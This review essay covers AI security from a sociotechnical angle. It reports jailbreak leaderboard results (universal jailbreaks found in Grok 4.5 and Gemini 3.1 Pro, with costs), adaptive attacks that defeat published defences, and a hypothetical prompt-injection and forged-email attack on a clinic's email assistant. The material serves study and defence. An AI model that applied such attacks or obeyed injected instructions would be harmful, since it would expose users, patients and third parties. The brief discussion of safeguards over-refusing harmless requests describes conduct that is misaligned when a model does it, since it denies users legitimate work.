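# Sociotechnical approaches to AI security and stakeholder conflict

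## What AI security means and who is affected by it

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people who try to attack, manipulate, steal or abuse them. The field grew out of computer security and research on how to fool machine-learning programs. It now covers chatbots, coding tools and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A sociotechnical approach treats people, organisations and rules as parts of the system, because outcomes arise from their interaction with the technology. This raises the question of whether anyone can call an AI system secure without saying where it runs, who uses it and who is being protected, and researchers disagree on the answer.

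### Security and safety

Computer security has a fairly settled vocabulary. American federal law, in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, defines information security as protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information is confidential if only people with permission can see it, has integrity if nobody can improperly alter or destroy it, and is available if people can get at it promptly and reliably. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeats this definition almost word for word in many of its publications. The definition depends on the words "unauthorised" and "improper", so it can't be applied until somebody has decided who may do what. Authorisation is permission to do something with a system, granted by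 someone entitled to grant it.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations and preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. They break any security problem into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is anything of value, such as the training data, the computers, a function the AI performs, or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The adversary is someone who means harm or wants something they have no right to, such as a criminal, a hostile state or a malicious employee. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the adversary violate a stated security requirement. Security engineers describe the asset, the adversary and the adversary's capabilities in a threat model, then test the system against it.

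Safety, on the same account, concerns harm that nobody intended. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message. Bob computes it again from what he received, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. This catches accidents but does not stop Eve, who intercepts the message, replaces it with *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and sends both on. To stop her, Alice needs a code MAC(*m*, *k*) that also depends on a secret key *k*, which she shares with Bob but Eve does not have. Eve and noise could do identical damage to the message, but only Eve can adapt to the defence.

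By this test, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure because a hacker can take it over remotely. A medical AI may keep its records confidential and still be unsafe because its bias harms some patients. Safety and security are harder to separate in other cases. Lin and colleagues, for example, list content filters among the mechanisms of safety but class an attacker's bypassing of them as a breach of security.

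Other published definitions separate safety from security differently. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues quote, classifies malicious use of AI as a safety matter and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks and leaks of source code. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) add accountability to the definition of security, arguing that agents now act with permissions borrowed from people, so people must be able to inspect and control what the agents do. They define safety as an AI system behaving ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, and this definition does not depend on intent.

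*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, uses "AI security" most broadly. It describes early work in the field as dealing mostly with inputs that fool classifiers and with corrupted training data. Its own definition also covers protecting model weights, assessing whether a model makes cyberattacks more likely, using AI in cyber defence, and containing AI agents that may themselves turn malicious. An agent can therefore be either the asset or the adversary, depending on the threat model. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the market for those services. That is a reason for some caution about so broad a scope, though the change in usage they describe is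 real. They also note that better wording can clear up some disagreements about terms, but that others come from different assumptions and goals and will remain, which applies to all of these definitions.

A practical advantage of the intent-based definition over other definitions is that anyone applying it must name an asset and an adversary. Much of the dispute over AI security is about who gets to name them.

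### What an assessment examines

A second source of confusion is what is being assessed. A *model* is the trained network without the software, people and rules around it. An *AI system* is a model together with its interface, tools, data and safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a provider uses to limit harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A *deployment setting* is the place where an AI system operates, along with the users, tasks, connected systems, institutions and laws there. The same model, with identical weights, might answer quiz questions on a public web page and pay invoices for a company. An adversary who controls its output gains very different things in these two settings.

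Writers on AI security often move between these objects. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's standard catalogue of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that they use "AI technology", "AI system" and "AI applications" interchangeably, and that "system" can mean, depending on context, the whole organisational or social ecosystem around the technology. A report that "the system resisted the attack" could therefore describe a test of a network alone, a finished product, or a product in use in an office. They also don't recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application.

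Six attacks from the research literature recur in the debate. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make a vision model read it as a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, an attacker changes what a model learns by controlling part of its training data. Users did this in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is damaging in itself if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct a typical example of a class in its training data, such as an image resembling those it learned from, but does not recover the original records. A jailbreak is a user's input that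 gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system then follows them against its user's wishes.

Vassilev and colleagues call the attack through outside material *indirect* prompt injection. They use "prompt injection" for a wider family of attacks, including those that users type in themselves. All of these attacks exploit the way an application joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt.

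Jailbreaks also fit poorly into the traditional scheme. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to write malware may have stolen nothing, and the service still runs for everyone else. The catalogue therefore lists "misuse" alongside violations of availability, integrity and privacy for attacks on generative AI. In misuse, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, which are often there to protect third parties. The people at risk may have no connection with the system.

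### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The word "sociotechnical" entered the study of work through coal mining. Miners had worked in small groups that organised their own work, until the mechanised longwall method, in which machines work along one long face of coal, broke these groups up. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, argued that both safety and output had depended on the groups, which the new method's planners had not counted as part of the production process. The lesson was that an organisation should design its technology and its social arrangements together.

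In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues give a later account of research by the same body, the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations. They trace the practice of treating each production unit as a "socio-technical system" to that first mining study. Their own fieldwork compared pits at different levels of mechanisation, and a parallel project applied the idea in the Indian textile industry. In some of the pits, the teams regulated themselves, and their members could do one another's jobs and shared the pay equally.

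Adams and Sasse (1999) made a similar argument about computer security in *Users Are Not The Enemy*. They observed that many security departments treated users as a risk to be controlled, assuming that most were careless and unmotivated. They found that employees did undermine password systems, some knowingly and some not, but traced much of this behaviour to how organisations had set up the security mechanisms. Employees had to remember a different password for each application, and the passwords kept expiring. Their behaviour also depended on whether the rules seemed compatible with the job and how sensitive they thought the information was.

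The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* link the research to a practical worry at BT, the British telecommunications company, where the cost of resetting passwords was rising. Staff could not cope with the work that the security policies created, and they found ways around the policies. A company can also train its employees to fall for an attack. If the IT department regularly phones people and asks for their passwords, they have little chance of recognising a stranger who does the same. Testing the password software would not reveal this weakness, because the software works as intended. Research on such problems soon had its own venue, the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, which first met in 2005.

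### The clinic's email assistant

Password research mostly concerned employees and their organisations, but AI systems affect a wider range of people. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, runs, uses or is affected by a system, including people who never chose to deal with it. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) sorts those whom attacks on AI or misuse of it can hurt into consumers, non-consumers (people who do not use the AI), society and AI system providers. It identifies 36 kinds of harm, of which 13 fall on non-consumers, 12 on consumers, nine on society and two on providers. These counts do not measure how often a harm occurs or how bad it is. It is still surprising that consumers rank second, given that the literature mostly catalogues attacks and defences. Kato and colleagues add that misuse can injure people even when confidentiality, integrity and availability all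 hold, because a criminal writing convincing fraudulent emails needs an AI that works well.

A hypothetical medical clinic illustrates the conflicts. The clinic installs an AI assistant that reads all its incoming email. The assistant answers routine questions, books and moves appointments, looks up patient records when a reply requires it, and passes everything else to the receptionist. The clinic rents the assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a model owned by a model provider. Patients write to the same address as before, and some do not know that a machine now reads their messages. An insurer that pays for many of the treatments also writes to this address to request documents supporting claims. Anybody else who knows the address can write to it too, including someone who hides instructions for the assistant in an email.

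People affected by an AI assistant that handles a clinic's messages mean different things when they ask whether it is secure. A patient wants to know whether anyone outside her care, possibly including the insurer, can learn what she wrote. The receptionist wants to know whether a forged message can trick the assistant into a mistake for which she will be blamed. The clinic wants to protect its records and keep its inbox working. The insurer is concerned about false claims, which might come from the clinic itself. The vendor worries that one customer could reach another customer's data, and the model provider worries that someone could steal the model's weights or get around its safeguards.

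These concerns overlap, and a single defence may serve several of them, but they involve different assets and adversaries. The insurer's request for a patient's full file, for example, could count as ordinary business under one threat model and as an intrusion under another.

There are three competing positions on how to assess a system like this. The first is that security is a property of the model and its safeguards, which testers can examine before deployment. The second is that a system can only be secure in a particular deployment setting, so the same assistant may be secure in one clinic and insecure in another. The third is that securing a system means taking sides between the people it affects, and that a claim of security is incomplete without saying whom the system protects and against whom.

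## The case for testing security in the model and its safeguards

A model provider has to decide whether to release a model before the clinic, or any other customer, has built anything on it, so nobody can list the deployment settings yet. If people could judge security only one setting at a time, the provider would have no basis for this decision, which it makes on everyone's behalf. Governments that review models before release have the same problem. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs US agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for these reviews and to set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model gets special treatment. Such a threshold has to refer to the model, because little else exists before release.

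A common test also lets outsiders compare providers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that companies describe their safeguards in their own terms and usually measure each model against its predecessor. This can show customers that a model has improved, but not whether a rival's is better protected. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, likewise found no agreed way to judge or compare safeguards. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for red teaming, in which people or programs act as a system's adversaries, as the second most cost-effective of their proposals. Comparison matters because an attacker refused by one chatbot can try another,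 so the public's protection depends heavily on the least protected capable model that attackers can reach.

The provider is often the best party to repair a flaw, too. If it hosts the model itself, one change protects every customer, even those unaware of the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic made this kind of repair to its Claude Fable 5 model, which returned on 1 July 2026 after a suspension (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company trained a new classifier, a program that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden, to block a reported technique. The service now passes blocked requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

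The drawbacks of a central repair also reach every user. Anthropic warned that the classifier may flag harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The argument covers only models that the provider hosts, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's filters.

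Another argument for testing the model and its safeguards is that some outputs are dangerous in any setting. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a public chatbot or a clinic's email assistant. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that safety is a property of models, and O'Keefe has answered them, but this argument requires only that there be some outputs nobody should get in any setting. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report, tried to collect requests for such outputs. They asked outside experts whether an attacker could make each request look innocent without changing its substance. A request for a gun to shoot into a crowd does not qualify, because the attacker can leave out the crowd and ask how to get a gun. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives,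 where the same procedures have industrial and teaching uses. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, an older benchmark, looked for "universal harm" but conceded that definitions of harm depend on what a product is for. Some outputs are probably harmful everywhere, but the class is small and its boundary is uncertain.

### How an attack becomes a score

Testers first choose a set of forbidden tasks, a limit on what the attacker may try, and a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as help. The simplest result is the attack success rate. If *s* of *n* attempts succeed, the rate is *s*/*n*.

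An attack success rate means little unless the limits on the attacker are also reported, such as the number of attempts allowed. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same system if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100. Averaging across attacks can also mislead. If 1,499 of 1,500 attacks never work and the remaining one works on every request, the average success rate is below 0.1%, yet anyone who has that attack can get the system to comply with any request. Some testers therefore count the attacks that work reliably, or estimate the cost of finding one.

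A system can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one and scores wrongful refusals separately. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that grades a system by the same criteria with and without an attack, so the difference between the results measures the attack's effect.

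Neither approach measures how much the attacker gains. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating for jailbreaks that gives most weight to this gain. The draft comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. A jailbreak that gets a model to help knock a website offline receives a low rating if criminals can already buy that service elsewhere. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet, but the idea is sensible. It also makes a jailbreak's severity depend partly on what other tools are available.

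### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

The most systematic public comparison is the leaderboard that FAR.AI launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They prepared 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half openly state a harmful purpose. The attacks combine 67 techniques, most of which the team adapted from public sources. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

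Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the team screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a given domain, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least 54 of all 72 (75%). An attack that passed all three stages counts as a *universal jailbreak* for that model and domain.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which is the basis for FAR.AI's headline that each model could be broken for under $300.

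For the two models that resisted all their attacks, Timm and colleagues estimate that a successful attack would cost at least about $14,200. They base this on the rule of three, a standard statistical result. If none of *n* randomly drawn attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* of all such attacks would, because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is roughly 0.05. The estimate applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool, and someone with a different kind of attack might spend far less. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which the team found no successful attack, so it reflects how much they searched and cannot show whether Claude or GPT is more secure.

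The dollar figures also depend on the assumed attacker, which makes them much less reliable than the ranking of models. In a second calculation, Timm and colleagues multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to check one attack and by the number of attacks tried before one works, and they correct for near-copies of the same jailbreak. If the attacker runs a cheap screen first, breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581 in the four domains where it broke, so "under $300" is no longer true. Without the screen, it costs $1,900 to $6,200. The order of the models stays the same throughout, but the order of the domains changes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, while in the second calculation it is the most expensive of the four in which Grok broke, at $206.

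Grading is another source of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored every answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and the team compared its scores with human labels on 600 answers. The grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In biology it missed 33%. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biological request would score 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread evenly, since ten attacks did meet the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but they still make the absence of biological jailbreaks weaker evidence than it appears. The 600 answers also included no true jailbreaks of a Claude or GPT model, so the miss rate for those models is unknown.

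### What lies in the model and what lies in the service

Timm and colleagues sent every attack through the provider's own online service, so they were testing an AI system, although people speak of testing "the model". Some of the system's safeguards are in the model itself, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and to put the provider's instructions above the user's. Others are in the service around it, such as filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals. A thief who copied the weights would get the safeguards in the model but not those in the service.

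The leaderboard partly shows the division between the model and its safeguards. The team also sent the forbidden requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model could answer. The table lists these shares next to the cost, from the second calculation, for an attacker who screens first. Where the table gives two shares, there is one for each set of requests.

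| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked by service | Grok 4.5: cost of a universal jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked by service | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81% and 83% | over $14,200 | 97% and 100% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% and 39% | $102 | 3% and 0% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% and 8% | $136 | 0% and 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% and 0% | $164 | 0% and 0% | $316 |
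| Cyber | 0% and 0% | $206 | 0% and 0% | $581 |

Both models resisted the attacks in biology, the only domain where their providers blocked most requests before they reached the model. This suggests that the filters were responsible for much of the resistance, although the grader's misses in biology may account for some of it. But GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in every domain, even though OpenAI's service blocked most requests only in biology and cyber and at most 20% in the others. In those other domains, either the model's training or a later filter stopped the attacks that got through, and the published results do not show which. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Fable 5, so those trials do not show how the model would have answered.

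The team tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier. Testers using the same product in early June would have met different safeguards. Customers may also reach a model through different platforms or levels of access, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report on each major configuration separately. It adds that current evaluations leave out parts of the defence, including access controls and monitoring after release. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may lose the account before finding anything, and the dollar estimates do not include that risk.

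Another leaderboard has the same two extremes. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), by F5, a company that sells AI security products, reports that Fable 5 entered F5's security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The ranking differs for other threats. In prompt injection tests by the company Gray Swan, Google's Gemini 4 models did best, and attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These models are newer than the one FAR.AI broke, so the results do not conflict, but a single ranking of "the most secure models" would hide how security varies by threat.

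### What adaptive testing has found

All of FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. A determined attacker would watch how the system responds and change the attack accordingly, but Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because running them across the whole test would have taken too many resources.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. They tested 12 published defences this way. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original developers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model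 trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The strongest of four filters still failed 71% of the time.

People were better than software at breaking the defences. More than 500 people joined a red-teaming competition, and on a selected group of cases they collectively broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of those cases. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated graders are also models that attacks can fool.

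These results don't show that the leading commercial systems would fall as easily. Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked single defences, whereas large providers stack several, and they tested whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing that took. In a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says these stacks have improved because of targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, and that greater capability alone makes models only slightly more robust. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. But iAfrica also reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. If no attack on a fixed list succeeds, that is weak evidence of security. It is much stronger evidence if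 skilled people who know the defence spend a long time trying to break it and fail.

### The worst-case argument

Suppose that testers do all this and the system holds. Can they say that it is secure in the clinic, which they have never seen? The argument that they can runs as follows:

1. The test exposes the system to the strongest adversary.
2. Every deployment setting contains only weaker adversaries.
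3. So a system that passes the test is secure in every deployment setting.

Cryptographers have successfully used much the same reasoning. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Alice's message carries a keyed code. If nobody with feasible computing power can forge that code, cryptographers don't need to test it again for each kind of message, whether a birthday greeting or a bank transfer.

The adaptive tests show that the first premise is often false for AI systems, though more effort could bring it closer to the truth. The second premise has a deeper problem, because "weaker" makes sense only if the adversaries in the test and in the clinic are attempting the same thing by the same route. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the deployment adds no asset, tool or input channel that the test lacked. Let *T* be the set of attacks possible in the test and *D* the set possible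 in the deployment. A pass carries over only if every attack in *D* is also in *T* and the security requirement is the same. The deployment determines which attacks are in *D*, and an adversary's skill affects how many of them they can find.

The missing premise fails for the clinic in all three ways. In FAR.AI's test, the attacker was the user, typing in a plain chat, and the graders looked for dangerous knowledge in the reply. The clinic's assistant reads email from strangers, can open patient records and can move appointments. Someone with no knowledge of jailbreaks might forge an email from a patient and learn when she will next be at the clinic. The reply would contain nothing on any list of forbidden content, and sending it to the patient herself would be good service. The assistant could withstand all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks and still send it to the attacker. Ordinary software faults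 may contribute too. In *Breaking agent backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues point out that agents mix the weaknesses of language models with conventional security risks.

Testers can add tools and incoming messages to the test, as Nasr and colleagues did when they ran part of their study on simulated agent tasks. This helps with the tools and messages the testers thought of, but the software vendor may connect another tool next month. And the more closely the test resembles the clinic, the less of it the provider can run before the clinic becomes a customer.

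The worst-case argument is much stronger for dangerous knowledge. The asset there is the safety of people outside the system, which stays the same wherever the model runs. Connecting the model to a patient database does not make instructions for a nerve agent more harmful. If the provider's safeguards cover every route to the model, passing a test against strong adaptive attackers is good evidence for all of its customers. A failure matters beyond those customers, because someone who wants the instructions needs only one service that will give them. Passing the same test still leaves most of the work of protecting the patient's records and appointments to be done.

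## The case for judging security only in its deployment setting

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that testing a model can't settle most questions about its misuse. They write about safety, but misuse involves someone who means harm, so it also counts as security under the intent-based definition.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might warn of an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, and a criminal who asks a model to write the email has no reason to show it the page. The argument has four steps:

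1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the user will do with the answer.
2. The user can leave that out of the request.
3. The model then receives the same text from criminals and honest users, and cannot tell them apart.
4. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model.

If criminals writing phishing emails and marketers send a model requests with the same wording, it refuses the same fraction of each group. To stop 90% of the criminals, it has to refuse 90% of the marketers. The criminals don't need a jailbreak, so even a model that resisted every jailbreak would have this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences at the point where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. These also stop phishing emails that people write themselves.

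The same pattern appears in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. In biology, most of the questions a would-be terrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, and a student might ask the same ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That judgement was about the models of 2024 and needs checking against each new generation, but the overlap in questions does not depend on it.

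Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. One reason may be that in prompt injection the attacker's instructions have to reach the model, so there is something to detect. But the same words, such as "please move my appointment to Friday", can be a harmless request from a patient or an attack by someone impersonating her. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

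Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images of people who had not consented as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone consented. Many developers refuse all such images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The correction suggests that a better test than a list of exceptions is whether the harm is serious and few honest users need the same output. Refusal by the model works well under those conditions, which hold for nerve agent instructions but not for office emails.

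In his May 2024 reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the titles suggest. His claim is about where to intervene, and they agree that red teaming and training models to refuse are useful. Their claim is mostly about where people can determine whether a system is safe. A car maker can improve the brakes in the factory even though the stopping distance also depends on the road. O'Keefe is right that the title of their essay is too sweeping, but he does not show how a model could distinguish between users who send it the same words.

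### Whether more context solves the problem

AI systems now often have more context than a single request. A model with a long context window can process a whole conversation or a folder of files. An agent that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and sends out the link has the malicious part of the attack in its context. Providers can also review whole accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging requests one at a time. An analyst may be able to review hundreds of a user's requests, and sometimes an attack that has already happened.

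Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that safeguards usually infer a user's purpose from the request itself, where the user can invent one. Because the user supplies most of the context, these safeguards catch careless criminals better than careful ones. An attacker can also break a suspicious question into innocent-looking ones, which he could spread over several accounts. For example, instead of asking how to hide a virus from the immune system, he can ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

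Wybitul proposes getting the context from a source that is harder to fake. A provider would sort answers into risk categories and release those on advanced virology, for instance, only to users whose institutions had confirmed their affiliation. Everyday questions would need no check. The proposal is untested, and he acknowledges the drawbacks of reduced privacy and unequal access. A credential also doesn't show what a user will do with the answers.

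Public evidence on account monitoring is thin. Narayanan and Kapoor complained of this in 2024, and FAR.AI's cost estimates from 2026 still leave out the chance that an attacker loses the account. The argument is probably weaker for agents than for chatbots, because agents have more context and carry out more of the task themselves. But identity checks, account records and reports of attacks all come from outside the model, where Narayanan and Kapoor said the main defences should be.

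### Accidents among working parts

Safety engineers reached a similar view of accidents through different reasoning. Nancy Leveson is a pioneer of system safety, which deals with hazards across a whole system rather than part by part. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes her work with Moses, which treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from interactions among a system's components. Engineers control it by constraining how the components behave and interact. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as designed.

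In the clinic, for example, the assistant might move an appointment whenever a patient asks, while another program immediately offers the freed slot to someone on the waiting list. Each program works on its own, but when both are running, a forged email can make a patient lose her slot before the receptionist can correct the mistake.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, with full access to how the systems worked. The vulnerabilities they found often came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next ones had to act on data their designers had not planned for. Making each model more accurate did not fix these errors. Interactions matter even more in security than in safety, because an attacker can look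 for and cause a combination of events that would rarely happen by accident.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses Leveson's work to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*. The report defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the people who use and operate the system, and therefore measures such as training requirements and bans. He also thinks the report confuses safety with reliability, which testers can measure on a model alone. In his view, reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Weather predictions are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

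The weather example is more useful for security because it shows how a system can tolerate an unreliable part if something else catches the errors. With a similar check in place, a clinic might use an assistant that sometimes falls for forged emails. The facial recognition example shows only that people can misuse a working tool, which nobody disputes. Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that nobody can state safety requirements without a context. But a provider can state at least one requirement for every context, that its system should never give out working instructions for a nerve agent. His advice to consider simpler models in safety-critical settings is sensible whether or not that claim is true.

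McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, try to connect the two kinds of assessment. They call work on general models "upstream" safety and work on a product in its place of use "downstream" safety. Their example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot. Testing the robot alone would not show which safeguard it needs, because that depends on where it works. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

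Some standards let engineers assess a part without knowing how anyone will use it. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for an electric car's motor. A car may have a motor at each wheel, motors only at the back, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, and the engineers have to analyse every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

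McDermid and colleagues still see a purpose for upstream tests. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that testers could describe how a model tends to fail, and downstream engineers could then ask whether each failure would be dangerous in their product. This would help a provider that must decide whether to release a model before it has any customers. The provider could publish what it knows about the model's failures without claiming to know what effects they would have in a clinic.

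### When a flaw becomes a vulnerability

Standard computer security vocabulary already allows for differences between deployments. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition of the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles reports of software flaws. The Center defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The cause may be a software defect, a configuration, an interaction between systems or a change in the environment.

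A model might tend to follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. If it summarises articles that visitors paste into a public web page, and has no tools or private data, a hidden instruction can spoil a summary but do little else. In a clinic, the same tendency might let a stranger obtain a patient's records, which would violate a policy that only the clinic has.

Spring and colleagues also describe a rule that could help divide responsibility. The CVE programme gives known software vulnerabilities a common identifier. If a flaw affects many products that share a protocol (a method of exchanging data), the programme assigns one identifier to the protocol only if there is no secure way to use it. Otherwise, each product gets its own. Applied to AI, the rule would make a flaw the model provider's responsibility if nobody could deploy the model securely, and the customer's if a secure deployment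 was possible. This would not settle every case, since a secure deployment might be possible but too restricted to be useful.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies can deal with attacks without a robust model (one that is hard for an adversary to fool). They define risk exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. A robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, so it is worth having only if it prevents more damage than its extra mistakes cause.

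Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *f* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Raff and colleagues assume that the ordinary model gets every attack wrong, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when *z* = *fA*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of training it.

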